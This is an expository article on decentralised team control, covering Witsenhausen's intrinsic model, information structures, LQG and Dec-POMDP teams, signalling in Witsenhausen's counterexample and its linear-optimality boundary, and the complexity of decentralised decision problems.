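# Information Structure and Locality in Decentralised Control: When a Partially Observed Team Can Be Optimised

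## Teams, what each member knows, and what "tractable" means

Decentralised control is the study of systems controlled by several decision makers, each acting on information that the others may lack. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) describes such a group as a team when all its members share a single payoff, and traces the problem back to Jacob Marschak's work in the 1950s. The power grid is a common example, because the control centre at each generator receives only local measurements but its actions can affect the whole grid.

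The members of a team share one objective, so none can gain by deceiving another, as a player in a game might. They also agree on how the world works, a condition that Mahajan and Yüksel include in the definition of a team in *Team Decision Theory*. They can therefore choose all their policies together before anything happens, where a policy is a rule that maps what a member knows to an action. After that, each member sees its own share of events. If every member knew what all the others knew, the team would behave as a single controller, for which the theory is well developed. How much harder the problem becomes without such sharing depends mostly on the relation between what each member knows and whom it affects.

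### The intrinsic model

Hans Witsenhausen proposed the most general description of such problems in 1971, under the name of the intrinsic model. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give a version for teams that act in a fixed order. It has these parts:

- a random quantity ω with a known probability distribution, which holds all the uncertainty in the problem (starting conditions, disturbances, sensor noise);
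- n members, who act in the order 1, 2, …, n, member i choosing an action uᵢ from its own set of actions;
- for each member an observation yᵢ = ηᵢ(ω, u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁), which may depend on chance and on earlier actions;
- for each member a policy γᵢ, so that uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ);
- a cost c(ω, u₁, …, uₙ), whose expected value J(γ) the team wants to make as small as possible.

The functions η₁, …, ηₙ form the information structure, which specifies what each member knows and when. "Observation" here means all the information a member can use to make a decision, including memories and messages.

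Each member acts exactly once. A thermostat that acts at noon and again at one o'clock counts as two members, even if it forgets nothing, because it has different information at the two times. Saldi and Yüksel (2022), in *Geometry of information structures, strategic measures and associated stochastic control topologies*, cite concise descriptions of information structures as an advantage of this convention. The fixed order is a real restriction. If chance or earlier actions decide who moves next, one must first show that the members cannot end up waiting for each other.

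Mahajan and colleagues include a team problem small enough to solve by hand. The world is in one of three states, ω₁, ω₂ or ω₃. Member 1 chooses up or down, and member 2 chooses left or right. Member 1 knows only whether the state is ω₁, and member 2 knows only whether it is ω₃. The losses are as follows, with the probability of each state in the heading.

| Actions | ω₁ (0.3) | ω₂ (0.3) | ω₃ (0.4) |
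|---|---|---|---|
| up, left | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| up, right | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| down, left | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| down, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each member has two possible observations and two actions, so each has 2² = 4 policies, and the team has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of policies to compare. In the best pair, member 1 plays up in ω₁ and down otherwise, while member 2 plays left in ω₃ and right otherwise. The losses in the three states are 0, 1 and 0, and the expected cost is 0.3. The next best pair has an expected cost of 0.6.

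A single controller who saw the state exactly could not get the cost below 0.3 either, so splitting the information does not raise this team's cost. In ω₂, member 1 has to act as it would in ω₃ and member 2 as it would in ω₁. With these numbers, the resulting pair of actions, down and right, happens to be the best one in ω₂. Without any observations, the team could do no better than always playing up and left, at a cost of 1.3.

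Comparing every pair of policies quickly becomes infeasible. Suppose a member receives one binary observation per step for five steps and remembers them all. It can then face 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different histories, and with two actions available at each, it has 2⁶² policies. Two such members have about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of policies.

### Two notions of optimality

A choice of policies is team-optimal if no other choice has a lower expected cost. It is person-by-person optimal if no single member can lower the expected cost by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Person-by-person optimality is much easier to work with, because fixing everyone else's policy leaves a problem with one decision maker. Every team-optimal choice is also person-by-person optimal, but the converse is false, as Ho and Chu noted.

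A two-by-two coordination game shows that a person-by-person optimum need not be a team optimum. Two members observe nothing and each choose A or B. The cost is 0 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 2 if they differ. At (B, B) either member would raise the cost from 1 to 2 by switching alone, so the pair is person-by-person optimal, yet (A, A) is better. If the costs of 1 and 2 become 1,000 and 1,001, (B, B) is still person-by-person optimal, but its cost is now 1,000 above the team optimum. Mahajan and Mannan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that in general a person-by-person optimum can be arbitrarily bad compared with the team optimum.

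If no action affects anyone's observation, and the cost is convex and continuously differentiable in the actions, then under mild technical conditions every person-by-person optimum is team-optimal. This is because when no member can lower the expected cost alone, the derivative of that cost with respect to each member's policy is zero, and a smooth convex function is at its minimum where all its derivatives are zero.

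When a convex cost is not smooth, a pair of decisions that neither member can improve alone may still not be optimal for the team. For example, the cost |u₁ + u₂| + 2|u₁ − u₂| is convex but has kinks. It equals 2 at u₁ = u₂ = 1, and either member moving alone increases it, but it is zero at u₁ = u₂ = 0. Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, notes the same limitation for piecewise linear payoffs in general.

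### Kinds of information structure

An information structure is static if every observation depends on ω alone, as in the three-state example. It is dynamic if at least one member's action affects what another member observes. In a dynamic team, members can use signalling, which means informing another member through an action that changes what that member will observe. Signalling makes the two-controller problem that Witsenhausen (1968) posed in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* difficult.

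A second classification concerns what later members know about earlier ones. In a classical structure, each member knows everything that all earlier members knew. A single controller with perfect memory has this structure, and a team that has it is in effect a single controller. Partial nestedness (also "quasiclassical") is a weaker requirement: if one member's action affects what another observes, the second member must also know what the first knew. Structures that are neither classical nor partially nested are nonclassical. The three-state team is not classical, because member 2 does not know what member 1 saw, but it is trivially partially nested, because no member's action affects what another observes.

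*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026) gives a simple example of a nonclassical information structure. The first controller sees the state exactly and changes it. Each later controller sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left, and receives none of the earlier observations. Each controller's action therefore affects what the next one observes, but the next one does not know what its predecessor knew. If each controller also received all the earlier observations, the structure would be classical and the optimal cost would have a closed formula. That cost is a lower bound for the original team, since members can always ignore extra information.

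Witsenhausen showed in 1988 that a large class of dynamic teams can be rewritten as static ones. Suppose each observation yᵢ has a probability density fᵢ, relative to some fixed reference distribution, that depends on chance and on earlier actions. One can then treat each yᵢ as if it were drawn independently from its reference distribution, and multiply the cost by f₁f₂⋯fₙ to compensate. Every policy keeps the same expected cost, but the members' influence on one another now appears in the cost instead of the observations. Saldi and Yüksel note that this always works when the observations take countably many values. It seldom helps with computation, because the new cost is usually neither quadratic nor convex. Mahajan and colleagues judge the method of little practical use because little is known about static teams with such costs.

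### States, LQG and the Dec-POMDP

Most applied work starts from a system that evolves in time. Its state x(t) is a summary of the present that, together with future actions and noise, determines the future. If m controllers act at every step t = 1, …, T, the state-space form of the team problem is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u₁(t), …, uₘ(t), w(t)),  yᵢ(t) = gᵢ(x(t), vᵢ(t)),

where w is a disturbance, the vᵢ are sensor noises, and the cost adds up over time. These equations leave the information structure open. One still has to say which past observations and actions each controller has at hand: everybody's, everybody's after a delay, everybody's at regular intervals, or only its own. In the intrinsic model this team has m × T members, one for each controller at each time, though in the state-space setting "member" ordinarily means the controller itself. Witsenhausen's 1971 version of this form is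 still in use; *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) starts from it and lists communication networks, queues and networked control among its applications.

Two special cases account for most of the theory. In the first, LQG, the dynamics and observations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + Bₘuₘ(t) + w(t),  yᵢ(t) = Cᵢx(t) + vᵢ(t),

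with a cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step. A single controller with perfect memory has an optimal policy here that is linear in what it has observed. You and Zhang (2026), in *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures*, use this model for a team that must decide what to tell one another as well as how to act.

The second case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which states, actions and observations all come from finite sets. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it by the probabilities of the next state given the current state and all members' actions, the probabilities of the observations, a reward for each state and joint action, and a horizon T. Maximising reward is equivalent to minimising cost.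 Each member's policy maps the history of its own observations to an action. With one member, the model is a POMDP, and if that member also sees the state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

Mahajan and Mannan describe two radio devices on a shared channel. Each device can store one packet, and the channel is idle or busy, so the system has eight states. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and exactly one device sends. Each device sees its own buffer and learns one step late what the other did, so a device with a packet has to guess whether the other has one too.

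In a POMDP the controller does not need its whole history. It can replace the history by its belief b, the probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where P and O are the transition and observation probabilities. The belief has a fixed size however long the history grows, and it supports a dynamic programme, a recursion that works backwards from the last step:

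Vₜ(b) = minᵤ E[c(x, u) + Vₜ₊₁(b′) | b, u].

Vₜ(b) is the lowest expected cost from time t on. The recursion replaces one search over entire policies with many small searches over single actions.

A team cannot copy this directly, because member 1 has to predict what member 2 will do, which depends on observations that member 1 has not seen and on a policy that the team is still designing. Member 1's belief about the state also depends on that policy, because member 2's actions affect the state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that in Dec-POMDPs, the single estimate that lets one agent summarise its history is not generally available to several agents.

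### The chain, and three meanings of "local"

Picture a corridor of m rooms, each with a heater, a thermometer and a controller. Let xᵢ(t) be how far room i is from its target temperature. The controller adds uᵢ(t), and part of the resulting heat then leaks into the rooms on either side. With zᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t),

xᵢ(t+1) = a zᵢ(t) + b [zᵢ₋₁(t) + zᵢ₊₁(t)] + wᵢ(t),  yᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t),

where the missing neighbour at either end counts as zero. The cost is the sum of xᵢ² + r uᵢ² over rooms and times, with r the price of heating or cooling. Each controller remembers its own readings and actions and hears nothing from the others. This is the chain: a row of controllers that each affect their neighbours one step later and see only their own noisy state. With Gaussian noise it is an LQG team; with temperatures, readings and heater settings rounded to finitely many levels it becomes a Dec-POMDP.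 Mahajan and colleagues draw the three-controller version of the same arrangement.

The chain has a nonclassical information structure whenever b is not zero. The first controller's action at time 1 affects the second room's temperature at time 2, and therefore the second controller's reading, but the second controller never learns the reading that prompted the action. If b is zero, the chain splits into m separate problems, each with one controller and perfect memory.

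The chain is local by construction in two senses. Its knowledge is local, meaning that each member observes only its own surroundings. Its influence is also local, meaning that an action affects nearby members first and distant ones later; the effect takes k steps to travel k rooms. Neither property implies the other. Generators on a grid may have local knowledge but far-reaching influence. If every thermometer in a corridor reports to every controller, influence is still local but knowledge is not.

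In the third sense, the optimal policy is local, meaning that a member could do as well as possible, or nearly so, with information from its neighbourhood alone. This is a claim about the solution and needs proof. Weak leakage makes it plausible that the heater in room 1 can ignore room 20. Noisy thermometers complicate this because heat passes between rooms, so a reading from next door also carries information about one's own room. Other rooms' readings can therefore help a member estimate its own room's temperature as well as anticipate the heat that will arrive.

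### Four meanings of "tractable"

Researchers call a team problem tractable for at least four different reasons, and a problem can qualify on one count and fail on another.

Sometimes the optimal policy has a simple form, such as a linear function of the observations or a comparison of one number with a threshold. Mahajan and colleagues describe two sensors that each take costly measurements of the same binary fact and decide when to stop and announce an answer, with a final cost that depends on both answers. Each sensor's optimal policy is to compute the probability that the fact is 0, continue measuring while that probability lies between two thresholds, and otherwise stop. This reduces the search from arbitrary functions to a few thresholds per step. The thresholds still have to be found, and the usual method, which improves one sensor's policy at a time, guarantees only a person-by-person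 optimum.

"Tractable" can also mean that the search is convex, so it has no local minima to get stuck in. In control theory this usually refers to the search for the best linear controller, which may not be the best controller overall. *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* (Rotkowitz, 2008) showed that for LQG teams the standard conditions for a convex search and for a linear optimum are equivalent wherever both are defined. With other costs, the equivalence can fail in either direction. Nonlinear controllers beat linear ones in one problem where the cost measures worst-case peaks, even though information is fully centralised and the search is therefore convex. Witsenhausen's two-controller set-up fails the convexity condition, yet linear controllers become optimal there when the cost measures worst-case energy instead of an average.

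Partially nested LQG teams have a convex reformulation, but You and Zhang point out that it may be too large to solve. This is one reason they look for tractability in a third sense, the existence of a dynamic programme. Under their conditions, and with the communication plan fixed in advance, they obtain one in the form of Riccati equations, which are matrix recursions that give the optimal linear policy step by step.

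In principle, however, every state-space team has a dynamic programme, so having one does not make a team tractable. In the construction that Mahajan and colleagues explain, a designer who observes nothing picks everyone's policies before the start. This turns the team problem into one with a single decision maker, and the state of that problem is the joint probability distribution of x(t) and everything that every controller knows at time t. The recursion is exact, but the distribution covers longer and longer histories, and each step minimises over functions from histories to actions. After ten binary observations a controller can have 1,024 different histories, so with two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. A useful dynamic programme needs a state that stops growing and a minimisation that someone can carry out.

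Computer scientists use a fourth, stricter standard, which requires a bound on the running time, preferably a polynomial in the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial bound exists for finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs in general, even with two members. If the members must learn the model from experience, the number of trials also needs a bound. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a condition on the information structure under which learning is tractable in that sense.

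For teams, tractability also depends on how the size of the problem is measured. A corridor of 20 rooms with ten temperature levels each has 10²⁰ joint states, and if every heater has two settings, there are about a million joint actions at each step. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of joint states is therefore exponential in the number of rooms. It may be fast enough for three rooms but too slow to use for twenty.

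## Signalling: why Witsenhausen's two-controller problem is hard

A single controller with perfect memory has a linear optimal policy in an LQG problem, and control theorists in the 1960s sometimes conjectured that linear policies were enough however the information was divided. Witsenhausen disproved this in 1968 with a team of two controllers that each act once. His problem became the standard test case for nonclassical information structures, but no paper determined exactly when linear policies are optimal in it until October 2026.

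### The problem

The initial state X₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes X₀ exactly and adds U₁ = γ₁(X₀), which leaves the state X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller observes only Y = X₁ + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. It subtracts U₂ = γ₂(Y), which leaves X₂ = X₁ − U₂. The team wants to minimise

k²E[U₁²] + E[X₂²],

where k > 0 sets the price of the first controller's effort.

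The first controller observes X₀ exactly but is penalised for acting, while the second has a noisy observation but no penalty. They are like two controllers from the corridor taking turns in the same room, the first with an exact thermometer and an expensive heater, the second with a noisy thermometer and a free heater. If the second controller also knew X₀, the cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could subtract X₀. The information structure is nonclassical because U₁ affects Y and the second controller does not know X₀.

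The second controller's policy is easy to find once the first's is fixed. Its task is to guess X₁ with the smallest mean squared error, and the best guess is the conditional mean E[X₁ | Y]. That leaves a search over one function, f(x) = x + γ₁(x), the state that the first controller leaves behind when it sees x:

J(f) = k²E[(f(X₀) − X₀)²] + E[(X₁ − E[X₁ | Y])²].

The first term is the effort and the second is the estimation error. Witsenhausen proved that a best f exists for every k and σ, but could not find it.

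### The best linear pair

Most numerical work uses σ = 5 and k = 0.2. Since k²σ² = 1, the first controller can cancel the state completely at a cost of 1. If it does nothing, the second controller has to estimate a Gaussian state of variance 25 through noise of variance 1, and the cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615.

A linear policy f(x) = αx lies between these extremes. It leaves a Gaussian state of variance 25α², so the cost is

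J(α) = (1 − α)² + 25α²/(1 + 25α²).

The derivative is zero when

(α² − α + 0.04)(α³ + 0.04α − 0.04) = 0.

The quadratic factor has roots α ≈ 0.042 and α ≈ 0.958, which are the two minima. The cubic has one real root, a local maximum between them. At either minimum α² + 0.04 = α, so the error term α²/(α² + 0.04) simplifies to α, and the cost is (1 − α)² + α = 1 − α + α² = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

These two equally good policies are near opposites. With α ≈ 0.042, the first controller cancels almost the whole state, which takes an effort of 0.918. With α ≈ 0.958, it hardly acts and leaves an error of 0.958. Neither policy is much better than doing nothing. Quanyan Zhu and Tamer Başar calculate in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the best linear policy improves on doing nothing by only 0.16 per cent.

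The best linear pair is nevertheless person-by-person optimal. If either controller uses a linear policy, the other faces an ordinary single-controller LQG problem, and its best reply is also linear. An algorithm that starts from this pair and improves one controller at a time therefore stops immediately at 0.96.

### Steps instead of lines

Witsenhausen's alternative was to leave the state at only two possible values. The first controller moves X₀ to +σ if it is positive and to −σ if it is negative. The mean of |X₀| is σ√(2/π), so the effort is

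k²E[(|X₀| − σ)²] = 2k²σ²(1 − √(2/π)) ≈ 0.4042.

The second controller now only has to tell +5 from −5 through noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its best estimate is 5 tanh(5Y), and its errors add about 0.00002 to the cost. The total cost is about 0.404, which is 58 per cent below the best linear cost.

Moving the state to ±h requires the least effort when the step height h is σ√(2/π) ≈ 3.99, the mean of |X₀|. Zhu and Başar find that the best step height reduces the cost to about 0.3648.

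More steps lower the total further. Suppose the first controller rounds X₀ to the nearest multiple of 7 and the second does the same with its reading. The rounding error is spread almost evenly between −3.5 and 3.5, so the effort averages about 0.04 × 49/12 ≈ 0.163. The second controller picks the wrong multiple only if the noise exceeds 3.5 in size. This happens about once in 2,150 trials and gives a squared error of 49, which adds 0.023 on average. The total is about 0.186.

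| Policy at σ = 5, k = 0.2 | Cost |
|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear pair | 0.96 |
| Two values, ±5 | 0.404 |
| Two values, best height | 0.365 |
| Rounding to multiples of 7 | 0.186 |
| Numerical search by Kron and colleagues | 0.1669 |

The last figure comes from *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012), which made no assumptions about the shape of the policies and reached 0.16692462, the lowest cost known at the time. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports that a local search published in 2017 achieved a lower cost than all earlier attempts. That search alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the action at each observation by a version of Newton's method, which on its own tends to produce a jagged policy.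 The second replaces the action at each observation with the one used at a nearby observation if that lowers the cost. This can move a point from one step of the staircase to the next, which small adjustments cannot do.

Searches of this kind usually find staircases whose steps slope slightly upwards. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain the slope as a compromise. Flat steps are the easiest for the second controller to read, but the first controller has to move every state all the way to its step. When effort is penalised heavily, the first controller can instead shift the state by one of a few fixed amounts, so that X₁ rises with X₀ at slope 1 between jumps instead of slope 0. The best policies found in searches have slopes between 0 and 1, which are steeper when effort is penalised more heavily.

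### An action that is also a message

The staircase works because of signalling. The second controller knows the first one's policy, so it knows that X₁ must be a multiple of 7. If it reads 7.8, it can infer that X₁ is almost certainly 7 and remove the state exactly. This is why the first controller moves 6.2 to 7, even though doing so makes the state larger and looks perverse as control.

The same double role makes the problem non-convex. Witsenhausen illustrated this with a simpler version in which X₀ takes only the values +σ and −σ. The first controller can help by pulling the two values together, so that little is left to correct, or by pushing them apart, so that the second controller can easily distinguish them. Either can be a local minimum, and a policy halfway between them can be worse than both. The Gaussian problem is also non-convex, even among linear policies. At σ = 5 and k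 = 0.2, the two best linear policies each have a cost of 0.96. Their average has α = 0.5 and a cost of 0.25 + 6.25/7.25 ≈ 1.11, but if the cost were convex, it could not exceed 0.96 there.

In 2011 Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, located the source of the trouble by searching over probability distributions instead of functions. Let P be the distribution of X₀ and Q that of X₁. The lowest possible cost is

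J* = min over Q of { k²W₂²(P, Q) + mmse(Q) }.

Here W₂²(P, Q), the squared Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory, is the smallest mean squared displacement that turns P into Q. On a line, the displacement is smallest when order is preserved, so that the lowest hundredth of P goes to the lowest hundredth of Q, and so on upwards. An optimal f is therefore increasing. The second term, mmse(Q), is the mean squared error of the second controller's best estimate.

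The transport term is convex in Q, but the estimation term is concave. To see why, suppose a coin toss decides whether X₁ comes from Q₁ or Q₂. An observer who sees the coin can estimate X₁ at least as well as one who does not, so the error for the mixture is at least the average of the two separate errors. The sum of a convex term and a concave term can have many local minima. Witsenhausen's computer experiments suggested that there are many stationary points, possibly infinitely many.

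The transport form also shows why a Gaussian team might do better with a nonlinear policy. Linear policies are exactly those that keep X₁ Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian requires the least control effort to reach from a Gaussian start, but it is also the hardest to estimate through Gaussian noise.

### The exact boundary of linear optimality

Wu and Verdú proved that linear policies are strictly suboptimal for every k below 0.564 once σ is large enough. They left open whether linear policies are suboptimal for all k and σ. This question is hard to approach by testing small changes to the best linear policy, because that policy already satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum.

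In October 2026 Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, answered it for every k and σ. They define a critical value k_c(σ). It is zero when σ ≤ 1/2. For larger σ,

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q between 0 and 1 solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

When k ≥ k_c(σ), the optimal pair of policies is linear and essentially unique. When k < k_c(σ), every optimal policy for the first controller is nonlinear. The threshold rises steeply just above σ = 1/2 and then approaches 2:

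| σ | k_c(σ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |

The usual test case, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, lies far inside the nonlinear region. Above the curve the solution is explicit. The first controller multiplies the state by α and the second multiplies its reading by α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²), where α is the unique solution between 0 and 1 of

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

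At the threshold, α = 1 − q². For σ = 5 this is about 0.9996, so when linear control becomes optimal, effort is penalised so heavily that the first controller hardly acts. At σ = 1, where the state is less uncertain, the threshold value is about 0.89, so the first controller still acts to some extent.

The theorem corrects a recent claim by Zhao and colleagues, who concluded from simulations with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 (σ² = 10 here) that linear policies are suboptimal for every k > 0. At that σ, the critical value of k is about 1.95, and no nonlinear policy can outperform the best linear one when k is at or above it.

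**Non-tame policies.** Lu and Li prove that, below the curve, no optimal policy for the first controller is tame, which is a stronger result than nonlinearity. A function is tame if its graph can be defined in some o-minimal structure. In logic, this is a system of functions and relations on the real numbers in which every definable set of numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. Polynomials are tame, and so is any staircase with finitely many steps, sloping or flat. The sine function on the whole line is not tame, because its zeros form an infinite set of separate points.

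A bounded tame function must eventually rise, fall or stay constant, so it approaches a limit. Lu and Li show that for an optimal f, the ratio f(x)/x stays bounded as x grows, so if f were tame, the ratio would approach a limit. Below the critical curve, however, the ratio keeps moving between two different limiting values in both directions, so f cannot be tame. This rules out an exact formula with finitely many polynomial pieces, as well as an exact optimum in any tame family with finitely many parameters.

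To prove this, Lu and Li suppose that f(x)/x approaches a limit α and look for an improvement among extreme states. For a very large threshold T, the first controller moves every state beyond T to a single value cT, with c > 1, and the second treats any reading close to cT as exactly cT. The error then becomes negligible. Most states beyond T are only just beyond it, so the effort for each is about k²(c − 1)²T². Under the old policies, effort and error together came to about k²(1 − α)T². The new policies therefore lower this total if c < 1 + √(1 − α).

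There is a risk of false alarms, because some readings near cT now come from ordinary states and the second controller misreads them. These false alarms must be much rarer than states beyond T. Far out in the tail, readings behave like a Gaussian variable with variance 1 + α²σ², so this requires c/√(1 + α²σ²) > 1/σ, or c > √(α² + 1/σ²). If some c satisfies both conditions, the change lowers the total cost and the old policy was not optimal. A policy that settles down to a ratio α can therefore be optimal only if

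√(α² + 1/σ²) ≥ 1 + √(1 − α).

**Why the conditions meet.** The other half of the proof shows that this inequality is also enough for a linear policy to be optimal. It uses the transport form. Let v = α²σ² be the variance of X₁ under the linear policy. Lu and Li show that replacing the Gaussian distribution N(0, v) with any other distribution Q changes the cost by exactly

(k² + 1/(1 + v)²) · W₂²(Q, N(0, v)) − I(Q).

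The first term is the price of departing from the Gaussian. The second, I(Q), is a relative Fisher information, and it measures how much the second controller gains by using the best estimate instead of the linear one. Observation noise blurs any departure from the Gaussian, which limits this gain. Lu and Li prove that I(Q) is always smaller than (1 + √(v/(1 + v)))² times the same W₂², unless Q is the Gaussian itself. The linear policy is therefore the unique optimum whenever

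k² + 1/(1 + v)² ≥ (1 + √(v/(1 + v)))².

Substituting the equation for α turns this condition into the inequality from the tail test, so no pair of k and σ is left undecided.

Lu and Li also checked the boundary curve numerically at 192 pairs of k and σ, searching for nonlinear policies that beat the best linear one. They found none at the 86 points above the curve, but found improvements at 39 of the 106 points below it. The other 67 points do not contradict the theorem, since the gain may be confined to states so rare that a search cannot detect it.

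### What remains unknown about the cost

Witsenhausen's problem is now partly solved, since the optimal policies and their cost are known for k ≥ k_c(σ). Below the curve, the theorem concerns the exact form of the best policy and does not establish that simpler policies have an appreciably higher cost. Wu and Verdú had already shown that piecewise constant policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost, although none can attain it. With σ = 5, states beyond ±25 occur about six times in ten million, so the policy's behaviour there hardly affects the average cost.

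The optimal cost at σ = 5 and k = 0.2 is still not known exactly. Each numerical policy gives an upper bound, but a lower bound must hold for every policy. The usual method, giving the second controller everything the first knew, yields a lower bound of only zero. Witsenhausen instead supposed that both controllers learn the size of X₀ but that the second does not learn its sign. For each size, this is the version with two starting values, which a computer can solve. Averaging those optimal costs over all sizes gives a positive lower bound, since the team could always ignore the extra information.

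Grover and Sahai, in *A Vector Version of Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, used information theory to improve on that bound for some parameter values. They replaced the single state with a long vector of states, because results about communication are often simpler for long blocks of data. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, then extended the approach to vectors of any length, including length 1, which is the original problem. They used a lower bound that accounts for unusually large noise to show that policies that round the state to a regular grid stay within a constant factor of the optimum for all k and σ. In the original problem, the numerical gap between these policies and the lower bound is at most a factor of 8.

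A factor of 8 is loose for engineering purposes, but linear policies have no such guarantee at all. With k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear pair costs 0.9999, while rounding to multiples of 10 costs about 0.0009, of which 0.0008 is effort. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai proved in 1999 that the ratio of the best linear cost to the cost of rounding has no upper limit. As k falls with kσ fixed at 1, the team can use steps wide enough to make misreadings rare while keeping effort very low, but the best linear cost approaches 1.

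The guarantee depends on the Gaussian distributions. If the state and noise can have arbitrary discrete distributions, even approximating the optimal cost is NP-hard, as *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) proves.

### The cost function matters as well

The information structure alone does not make linear policies fail. In 1987, Rajesh Bansal and Tamer Başar studied a family of two-controller teams with the same kind of nonclassical structure. According to Lu and Li, Bansal and Başar proved that linear policies are optimal for these teams if the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions.

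Witsenhausen's cost does contain such a product. Expanding (X₁ − U₂)² gives the term −2X₁U₂, in which the first controller chooses X₁ and the second chooses U₂. Now suppose that the second controller has to estimate the original state X₀ instead, so that the cost becomes

k²E[U₁²] + E[(X₀ − U₂)²].

Everything else stays the same, including what each controller observes. The product is now −2X₀U₂, and neither controller chooses X₀.

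A linear policy is optimal here because, for any given signal power P = E[X₁²], it can minimise both the effort and the second controller's error. The effort is lowest when X₁ is a positive multiple of X₀, because that makes the two as strongly correlated as possible. Information theory gives a lower bound of σ²/(1 + P) on the error, and a multiple of X₀ reaches that bound.

The first controller still signals in this version, because its action changes what the second observes, but it can no longer choose what the second has to estimate. In Witsenhausen's problem, rounding is worth the effort because it moves the state to a value that the second controller can easily guess.

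### Passing a signal along

In the chain, a controller in the middle of the corridor receives information through its neighbours' effects on its room and passes information on through its effects on theirs. The two-controller problem has no intermediate controller. Zhu and Başar added some in November 2026, in the multistage problem used earlier as an example of an information structure. The objective penalises the effort of every controller except the last, and the middle ones must read a signal and send a new one with the same action.

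Zhu and Başar restrict all controllers except the last to linear policies. Every state is then Gaussian, so its variance summarises everything earlier controllers did, and a dynamic programme with the variance as its only state variable gives the best linear policies. This simplification fails with nonlinear policies, because the next controller can exploit the whole shape of the state's distribution.

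A small state does not remove the local minima. With three controllers, σ = 5, k = 0.2 for both paying controllers and noise of variance 1 at each reading, Zhu and Başar found three:

| Linear solution | First controller's effort | Second controller's effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.492 | 0.901 |
| Cancel | 0.909 | 0.0001 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
| Defer | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

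In the relay solution, the first controller removes about half of the state and the second removes much of the rest. Sharing the work takes less total effort because effort grows with the square of the action. But relay is the best of the three solutions only while σ² lies between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either end of that range, the best policies jump to a different solution, so a designer who tracks one local minimum as conditions change can end up with a solution that is no longer the best.

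Zhu and Başar prove that, for any number of controllers, the benefit of linear signalling vanishes as σ grows. When the cost consists only of control effort and the final error, the cost of the best linear policy approaches that of using the last controller alone. A linear policy can make the state easier to estimate only by shrinking it, and the effort this takes grows with σ².

Rounding avoids that cost with three controllers, as it does with two. If the first controller rounds the state to a multiple of 7, the second does nothing, and the third rounds its reading, the total cost is again about 0.186, compared with 0.901 for the best linear solution found.

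## How hard arbitrary patterns are, and what sparse interaction saves

Witsenhausen's problem is a single team with one particular cost function, so its difficulty might not extend to other teams. Complexity theory covers whole classes of teams by studying how fast any algorithm's running time must grow with the size of the problem. For finite teams with arbitrary information structures, the results are discouraging even when each member acts only once.

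P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. The yes-or-no version of a team problem is to decide whether some choice of policies keeps the cost at or below a given level.

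### One decision each

The simplest case has no dynamics and no cost function. Two members each see one of finitely many observations and pick a decision, and a table lists which pairs of decisions are acceptable for each pair of observations. Someone who saw both observations could look up an acceptable pair, but the members cannot communicate. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked how hard it is to determine whether the two can still always reach an acceptable pair.

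If each of the two members has two possible decisions, the problem is in P because it reduces to 2-satisfiability. Each observation corresponds to a yes-or-no variable, the decision to take on seeing it, and each entry in the table restricts two of these variables. If one member has two possible decisions and the other has three, the problem is NP-complete. In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved that it is also NP-complete for three members with two possible decisions each, where every entry restricts three variables.

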